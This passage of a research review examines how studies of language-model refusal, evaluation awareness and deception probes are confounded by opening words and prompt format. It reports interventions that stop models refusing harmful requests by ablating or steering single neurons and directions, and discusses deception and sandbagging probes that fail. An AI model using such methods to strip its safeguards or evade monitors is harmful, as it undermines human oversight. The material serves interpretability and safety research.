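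The paper gives two refusal rates for the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B on what appear to be the same prompts, 90% in one table and 43.4% in another. It attributes the difference to using fewer examples to find neurons, but that cannot affect an unmodified model. The generation settings or the classifier probably differed. The paper also reports no ablation of random neurons, although switching off a random 0.1% of neurons would probably not produce effects as large as those in the instruction-tuned models.

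### Installing refusal through different sets of rows

Eswar and colleagues run the experiment in the opposite direction, zeroing the weight-matrix rows that most support compliance and checking whether the model refuses more. In Llama-3.1-8B, 77.6% of the rows ranked highest by one of their two attribution methods feed directly into a neuron's activation. Zeroing such a row switches off exactly one neuron, so most of the intervention is neuron ablation.

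Removing the rows picked by either attribution method, or by a combination of the two, raised this model's refusal rate on harmful requests about hate and crime to between 82% and 95%. The original rates across five kinds of harm ranged from 2.4% for legal topics to 48.8% for hate. For comparison, the researchers removed the same number of random rows from the same layers, three times for each kind of harm.

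| Kind of request | Refusals after zeroing the selected rows (%) | Average after zeroing random rows in the same layers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4 | 27.4 |
| Crime | 92.6 | 26.4 |
| Adult content | 49.8 | 4.3 |
| Medical | 76.8 | 0.3 |
| Legal | 56.0 | 0.5 |

This control is more demanding than the one for Qwen3-4B because it compares written replies and because the random removals had a substantial effect, lowering the refusal rate on hate from 48.8% to 27.4%. Anyone who sees fewer refusals after removing components should therefore check how much of the fall a random removal would cause. A ranking by average activation size did even worse, lowering the rate on hate to 12.4%, although it is among the most reproducible rankings.

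The edits also raised the refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, from 30% to between 57% and 88%, so the edited models may be responding to the tone of a request as much as to its harm. The edits for hate and crime lowered accuracy on a test of school maths by 22 to 34 percentage points. Some of the edits for medical and legal requests removed about a tenth of all rows and reduced maths accuracy to zero, and refusals from a model that damaged are weak evidence about how an intact one refuses.

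The two attribution methods selected largely different rows, yet both worked, so Eswar and colleagues conclude that the model implements refusal redundantly and that each set is one of many that would work. They claim that a set is sufficient and that random rows are not, but they don't claim that the model needs any particular row. A successful ablation therefore shows that changing these components is one way to change the behaviour, but it doesn't show that they are the refusal circuit.

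This study also has the answer-word problem, because the classifier that graded the replies is sensitive to refusal phrases. Eswar and colleagues find it reassuring that the edits also worked on 45 further categories of harm, but changing the topic does not test whether the result depends on wording. Grading the content of each reply apart from any refusal phrases would be a better check.

### Neurons that control a behaviour but score low

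Ablating high-scoring neurons can show which of them do nothing, but it misses low-scoring neurons that control the behaviour. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu looked for these by changing one neuron's output at a time and reading the text that followed. He compared two ways of finding candidates in Qwen2.5-3B, where he already knew of four neurons that could stop the model from refusing. One ranked neurons by a gradient, which estimates how much a tiny change in a neuron's output would shift the next token. The other used his contrastive screen, which compared harmful with harmless prompts, and then a filter to remove neurons likely to wreck the text.

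The top 20 neurons by gradient included none of the four, and 15 of the 20 had no effect. The screen and filter kept 19 neurons, including all four. Keeping all four is less impressive because Liu finds his candidates with contrastive comparisons. A fairer comparison is how often intervening on a listed neuron gave a coherent reply without a refusal. This happened in 54 of 456 trials (12%) for the screened neurons and in 18 of 480 (4%) for those ranked by gradient.

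The gradient fails because it only measures small, immediate effects on the next token, whereas the controlling neurons need a larger change and act through later layers. Liu tested only the gradient at the next token, and concedes that methods that average gradients over larger changes or follow the whole reply may do better. In Liu and colleagues' earlier comparison, gradient methods lowered the refusal gap more than perturbation probing on both Llama models. The studies used different models and gradients, but a method can be good at finding neurons that move the gap without being good at finding those that change the text.

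The refusal results also depend heavily on how Liu judged the replies. One Qwen neuron appeared to stop refusal almost every time when he checked only how the reply began, but its success rate was zero when he assessed the whole reply. With the most effective neuron in the Qwen2.5-3B comparison, the model gave coherent replies without a refusal on 20 of 24 prompts, but a check of their content found nothing genuinely harmful. In Llama-3.1-8B, another neuron prevented refusal in 62% of replies, but none of those replies contained anything a person could act on. The intervals for the two rates, 43 to 79% and 0 to 14%, do not overlap. Three of the six neurons Liu examined in that model did lead to usable content, so when the refusal opening disappears, the model has sometimes really stopped refusing.

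The clearest examples involve behaviours other than refusal, which are easier to score. One neuron in Qwen3-4B switched the reply from English to Chinese on all 12 prompts, although it ranked in the bottom few percent by gradient. It switched the language even when the prompt included an instruction to answer only in English. Liu also tried ten random neurons from the same layer, matched for how strongly they could affect the model's state, and none switched the language. Because the sample was only ten, up to 28% of such neurons could still have the effect.

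Ablating 200 high-scoring language neurons in this same model had no effect. The two results are compatible, because pushing a neuron shows that it can change the language, whereas ablating it tests whether the model normally depends on it. So even when ablating the top-ranked neurons has no effect, a single neuron may still be able to control the behaviour.

Another neuron, in Llama-3.1-8B, made the model multiply two numbers when told to add them. Liu could check this exactly, without a judge, and again none of ten matched random neurons had the effect. The gradient ranked this neuron last of 61 candidates. However strongly Liu pushed the neuron, the wrong operation never appeared in the first six tokens of a reply, only after about eight. A probe that measures only the first token of the answer would therefore have missed the effect.

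## Opening words and prompt format as confounds in other probes

Even when a probe lets the model reply freely instead of choosing between "Yes" and "No", the result can depend on particular words. Reading thousands of replies in full is slow, so researchers often judge refusal by the first word the model writes, or by the probability it gives to an opening phrase such as "I can't". Anything that makes the phrase more likely then counts as refusal. Probes of other behaviours have a similar weakness, because they may respond to the format of the prompt or the reply.

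### How well opening words identify refusals

Two studies of Llama models give very different estimates. Epifantsev and colleagues checked the first word of every free-text reply to their hazardous-knowledge questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, "I" was the first word of 99.5% of 3,713 refusals and 1.7% of 32,967 other replies. In Qwen3-8B, "I" or "As" was the first word of 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other replies.

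*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) studied how single training examples change refusal in Llama-3.2-3B, measuring refusal by the log-probability of "I can't". On a balanced sample, this measure ranked refused prompts above answered ones with an AUC of only 0.764. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B imply an AUC of 0.989 for a simple test that treats an opening "I" as a refusal.

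Much of the gap probably comes from how each study decided what a refusal was. Epifantsev and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I cannot". Replies containing these phrases usually begin with "I", so the 99.5% is partly circular. The search would have missed a refusal such as "This information could be dangerous", and missing it would not have lowered the figure. Habibi and colleagues rated 11,000 complete replies, using a language model and human reviewers, and counted partial and redirecting refusals as well as direct ones. The phrase "I can't" accounted for about 88% of the refusals they found.

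Measuring "I" also captures refusals that begin "I cannot" or "I'm not able to", which measuring "I can't" leaves out. How well "I" indicates refusal depends on the type of question. Llama-3.1-8B opened 59% of its non-refusing replies to exam-style questions with "The" or "To", but there are more reasons for a non-refusing reply to begin with "I" when the request is for advice or a story. Even on the exam-style questions, about 13% of the replies that opened with "I" were not refusals, because non-refusals were so much more common overall.

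The low AUC may also reflect a problem in the calculation. Habibi and colleagues say the log-probability of "I can't" is low even on prompts that the model refuses, and their decision thresholds are near −28, a probability below one in a trillion. But in another test, the same model gave the phrase an average probability of 63.1% on harmful prompts. The researchers may have formatted the prompts differently in the two calculations. If so, the phrase could be a better proxy for refusal than the AUC of 0.764 suggests.

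Their training experiment shows that the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. They fine-tuned the model on 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 helpful replies to harmless ones, adding "I can't provide this." to the start of each refusal. They measured refusal by the probability of "I can't" on 5,000 prompts, and by a language model's judgement of the first 30 tokens of each reply to 200 prompts. Accuracy here means refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The rates for harmless requests in the table follow from the reported precision and recall.

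| Measure of refusal | Harmful requests refused, before and after training (%) | Harmless requests refused, before and after (%) | Accuracy, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of "I can't" | 63.1, 98.3 | 0.6, 29.7 | 81.2, 84.3 |
| Judgement of the reply | 74, 97 | 4, 38 | 85.0, 79.5 |

Training improved the model as measured by the probability of the phrase, but made it worse according to the judge. Before training, the model seems to have refused some harmful requests with different wording, which the phrase measure did not detect. Training then taught it the phrase itself, so the measured gain was too large. The judged sample is small, but both measures clearly show that refusals of harmless requests increased.

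### A refusal direction that encodes "As"

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* studies cases where a model refuses because it does not know the answer. Qwen3-1.7B answered 402 of 784 factual questions wrongly and refused 147, all of them about events after its training data ended. Its refusals nearly always began with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". A linear classifier trained on the model's state just before the reply distinguished refusals from wrong answers with 89.4% accuracy.

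The researcher passed the classifier's direction through the model's output matrix, as if it were a final state, to see which words the direction favoured. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as". The next was "there", the model's second most common way to begin a refusal.

For the causal test, the researcher used 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and added the direction to the model's internal state once, at the last token of the prompt. The model then wrote its reply without further intervention. In a control, the researcher forced the reply to begin with "As" and did not change the internal state.

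| Intervention | Reply opens like a refusal | Reply judged to be a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% |
| Direction added, at 0.3 times the length of the state | 50% | 13% |
| Direction added, at 0.9 times | 97% | 30% |
| Direction added, at 1.8 times | 100% | 30% |
| "As" forced as the first word | 100% | 37% |

One question was who directed the film *Emilia Pérez*. The model normally gave a wrong name. With the direction added, it began "As of 2024" and then gave a different wrong name. A first-word measure would count this as a successful switch to refusal.

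The close match between adding the direction and forcing the word is limited evidence about the direction, because the researcher added the direction after the model's last layer. The state there is used only to choose the next token, and later tokens cannot access it. Whatever the direction represents, it could therefore change only the first word. The experiment is good evidence about how much the first word influences the rest of the reply, but it cannot show what the direction would do in an earlier layer.

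The same study also intervened earlier in Gemma 2 2B, at layer 19, where the change can affect later layers and later tokens. Up to 87% of wrong answers became refusals, but only when the added vector was about six times as long as the hidden state. Vectors shorter than the hidden state produced refusals in 30 to 40% of cases, compared with 3 to 20% for random directions. A refusal direction may therefore do more than select an opening word, although the evidence from moderate-strength interventions is limited.

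Subtracting the direction had a larger effect in Qwen3-1.7B. On 30 questions that the model normally refused, a push of 0.3 times the state's length reduced refusals to 40% of replies, and most of the other replies were wrong answers. Pushes of the same length along control directions left 29 or 30 of the 30 refusals in place. This intervention, too, can change only the first word, so the opening evidently affects whether this model refuses. The model often answers even when forced to begin with "As", and it usually answers when it begins with another word.

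A response's opening words can be an unreliable sign of refusal even without any intervention on the model. In the test of Llama 3.2 3B, all 12 wrong answers began like refusals, for example with "I'm not aware of...", before the model answered anyway.

The study also found that very different directions can have the same effect on a reply's opening. Adding the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature that favours "as" made all 30 wrong answers begin like refusals, although this direction is 81 degrees from the classifier's. Another feature, associated with apologies, was active on 97% of refusals, but strengthening it never made a reply begin with "Sorry" or "Oops" in 60 attempts. In this respect it resembles Liu and colleagues' readout neurons.

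### Whether a model refuses and how it refuses

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour, from declining to help with crimes to pointing out that a request lacks necessary information. They computed each direction just before the reply, using at least 32 prompts that called for that kind of refusal and as many harmless ones. Some directions were almost unrelated, such as those for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that sound harmful (cosine −0.06). Others were similar, such as those for hate speech and crime (0.92).

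The researchers then added each direction to the model's states on 200 test prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Every direction made refusals more common on both kinds of prompt, but the refusals differed, mainly in wording. A direction from requests that treat the model as a person made the model stress that it is not human, while one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Directions from safety datasets led to replies about harm and illegality.

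Joad and colleagues labelled the replies with a classifier and checked its labels by hand. A model can also refuse by saying that it does not understand. If they had instead measured the probability of "I can't", they might have mistaken a difference in the style of refusal for a difference in its rate, and concluded that some directions barely affect refusal.

Their claim that all the directions act as one switch is strongest for large interventions, where it is also least surprising. Adding the direction from requests that treat the model as a person made Gemma-2-9b refuse every harmful prompt and 97% of the harmless ones. Any two directions that make a model refuse nearly everything will look equally effective. The directions for refusals unrelated to safety took effect more gradually, and removing them left refusal rates of about 30 to 50% in Gemma. The evidence therefore supports a large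 shared component but not full equivalence.

The differences between the directions may partly reflect the datasets. The safety direction from the CoCoNot dataset had a cosine of 0.72 with the same dataset's direction for questions with no definite answer, but only 0.66 with a safety direction from WildGuardMix. But the CoCoNot safety direction also had a cosine of nearly 0.9 with the directions for hate speech and crime from a third dataset, SorryBench, so the source of the prompts cannot explain the whole pattern. Still, researchers who draw each kind of refusal from a different dataset could easily mistake differences in format for differences in refusal.

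### Controlling for shared templates

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built a dataset to reduce this problem. It contains 213 groups of four prompts on the same topic with similar wording. In each group, one prompt asks for something the model cannot know, such as the phone number of an invented person, and another asks for something it should not provide. Each of these two prompts has a control that removes the reason to refuse and changes little else. The researchers kept only groups in which all six of their models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls.

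Son and colleagues first measured how similar each model's states were on the two refusal prompts, and did the same for the two controls. In Llama-3-8B, the cosine was 0.898 between the refusals and 0.938 between the controls. The controls were more alike in every layer of all six models. The controls use the same templates as the refusals, and their states are very similar without any refusal. The result therefore does not rule out shared templates as the explanation for the similarity between the refusals, as Son and colleagues conclude it does. If refusal caused that similarity, the refusals should have been more alike than the controls, but they were less alike.

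Subtracting the controls gives better evidence. If $h$ is the state at the end of a prompt, the directions for knowledge refusals and safety refusals are

$$d_K = \overline{h_{KR}-h_{KC}}, \qquad d_S = \overline{h_{SR}-h_{SC}}$$

where $R$ marks a refusal prompt, $C$ its control, and the bar an average over the 213 groups. The topic and template largely cancel in each subtraction. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. This is a substantial overlap that shared wording cannot easily explain.

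Son and colleagues also split each direction into a common and a specific part, and report a common component of 0.92 to 0.95. These figures add no evidence, because they follow from the cosine. The common direction lies midway between the two, so for directions of unit length with cosine $c$ the component along it is always

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1+c}{2}}$$

Two unrelated directions at right angles would still have a common component of 0.71.

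The subtraction does not control for the opening word. Both refusal prompts lead to a refusal opening and both controls lead to an answer, so a direction that only prepares the word "I" would also remain after it. The directions agreed most between a quarter and half of the way through the models, which is earlier than we would expect if they encoded only an output word. But in Llama-3.1-8B the refusal opening starts to gain probability at about layer 11 of 32, within that range.

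The results of transfer between the two kinds of refusal are harder to explain by opening words alone. Classifiers trained to separate safety refusals from their controls were 80 to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but those trained on knowledge refusals were only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals. If both just detected the coming "I", they should have transferred about equally well. The knowledge-refusal classifiers probably depend partly on something specific to their prompts, such as an unfamiliar name. A useful further control would be to subtract a harmless prompt that the model answers with a sentence beginning with "I", which would cancel the opening as well as the template.

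### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao and colleagues found evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. When a model refuses a harmless request, its reply opens like any other refusal. If the states at the end of the instruction had encoded the coming word, these requests should have grouped with the refused harmful ones. They did not, so the opening word is unlikely to explain the grouping by harm.

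The later grouping by refusal is less conclusive because it appeared where the model is about to write its first word. At that point the states could encode a decision to refuse, the opening word, or both. Testing harmless requests that a model refuses can therefore separate refusal from harm, but not from the wording of the refusal.

A refusal direction may represent different things depending on where researchers compute it. Habibi and colleagues used the marker that closes the user's turn, which comes directly after the instruction and four tokens before the end of the prompt. Epifantsev and colleagues measured Llama-3.1-8B at the same position. This position is further from the response's opening word than the final token is, but it is also next to the position where Zhao and colleagues found that states grouped mainly by harm. Habibi and colleagues also computed their direction from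 the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so it may represent harm as much as refusal.

Intervening on the direction does not show whether it represents refusal or harm. When Habibi and colleagues removed it at layer 10, the model refused none of 16 harmful prompts, and when they added it, the model refused 15 of 16 harmless ones. A direction that represents harm would have the same effects if the model refuses because it detects harm. To distinguish the two, a researcher would also have to check whether the intervention changes the model's judgement of how harmful the request is.

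Their results do show that a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests does not necessarily control refusal. The directions at layers 7 and 10 separated the two groups about equally well, but the model still refused 9 of the 16 harmful prompts after the researchers removed the layer 7 direction.

Another result from the same study suggests that a model can recognise a sensitive subject without refusing. One feature responds to requests to characterise religious or ethnic groups, among other things. The model refused 32.0% of the 50 prompts that activated this feature most, compared with a baseline of 42.9%. Although the feature was more active on harmful prompts on average, a probe that treated it as a sign of refusal would be wrong in this model.

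### Evaluation awareness and the format of benchmarks

Format can also confound probes for behaviours other than refusal. Researchers sometimes look for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it, by training a linear classifier on the model's states to distinguish benchmark prompts from ordinary chat. According to Epifantsev and colleagues, Devbunova (2026) showed in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* that such classifiers mainly track the standard format of benchmarks rather than whether the context is an evaluation.

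In an extreme case, where every benchmark prompt has lettered options and no chat prompt does, a classifier can be perfectly accurate by detecting the options. Devbunova examined the classifiers under a controlled prompt structure, so that format no longer indicated whether a prompt was an evaluation.

A full test would vary the prompt's purpose and format independently, as in the factorial design for refusal. It would need test questions written as casual messages and ordinary users' questions written as benchmark items, alongside the usual versions of both. A classifier for evaluation awareness should follow the prompt's purpose in all four groups, while a format detector should follow the layout. This test is harder to design than the one for refusal because format is itself a clue. A model may correctly infer from a list of lettered options that it is being tested, and removing the list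 would then remove some of the evidence it relied on.

Devbunova's finding makes the classifiers' accuracy weaker evidence of evaluation awareness, but it does not show that models lack this awareness. Models' written remarks that they are probably being tested are still evidence of it, because they do not depend on a classifier, although the benchmark format may prompt them.

An easier control is to test how well the text of a prompt alone predicts the label. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* does this with simple classifiers that use the words of a question, its length, any year it mentions and similar features. A classifier trained on Qwen3-1.7B's internal states could tell with 98.2% accuracy whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended, but a classifier that used only the text reached 95.2%, mostly because the questions named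 a year.

The refusal classifier did better under this control. It beat the best text-based classifier by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and by 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B the margin was only 2.2 points, which is within the variation between test samples. So in Qwen and Gemma, the internal states contain information about refusal that simple features of the question do not. But this control does not cover the first word of the reply, and the Qwen classifier is the same one whose direction favours forms of "as".

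### Deception and the choice of tokens to average

Researchers who apply a probe to a finished reply instead of a prompt also have to decide which tokens to include. This choice changed the result in an experiment on deception. A researcher trained linear classifiers on role-play dialogues in which the assistant was either honest or deceptive, then applied the classifiers to multiple-choice replies labelled as honest or as sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). In all five models tested, the classifiers tended to rank the honest replies as more deceptive than the sandbagging ones, with AUCs of 0.157 to 0.273.

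The role-plays are free dialogue, but the sandbagging replies follow a fixed structure, so the difference in format might have caused the reversal. To test this, the researcher replaced each of 912 sandbagging replies with "After considering the question, my answer is" followed by the option in the original reply. They compared two versions of the classifier on Llama-3.2-3B. One used the average state over the whole reply in both training and testing, and the other used the average over the last four tokens.

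| Tokens averaged | AUC with the original replies | AUC with the fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

Making the format uniform raised the AUC under the whole-reply rule and lowered it under the rule that used only the last four tokens. The two changes in AUC differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval of 0.350 to 0.448. A researcher who had tried only one rule might have concluded that a uniform format partly repairs the classifier, or that it does harm, depending on which rule they chose.

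The dependence on token choice persisted in further checks. After the researcher corrected an error in how the training dialogues were assembled, the difference was still 0.395, and the opposite changes appeared in each source dataset separately. In earlier tests with whole-reply averages, removing only the formatting tags from the replies did not noticeably help, so the tags are probably not the main cause. The fixed sentence also removes the reasoning and shortens the reply, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. The result was confirmed in only one model.

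The classifiers showed little sign of detecting deception. Only one of the four AUCs is above 0.5, and only slightly. A question's source dataset predicted the honest or deceptive label with an AUC of 0.946, much better than any of the classifiers did. A classifier that responded to the question's subject could therefore score very well or very badly without representing deception.

Researchers who average a refusal probe over a written reply have to make the same choice, between the first few tokens and the whole reply. The first few tokens are mostly the refusal opening, while the whole reply also includes warnings, suggested alternatives and any help the model gives. A researcher could compute both averages, then give every reply the same neutral opening and measure again. If the probe distinguished refusals only before this change, it was probably detecting the opening.
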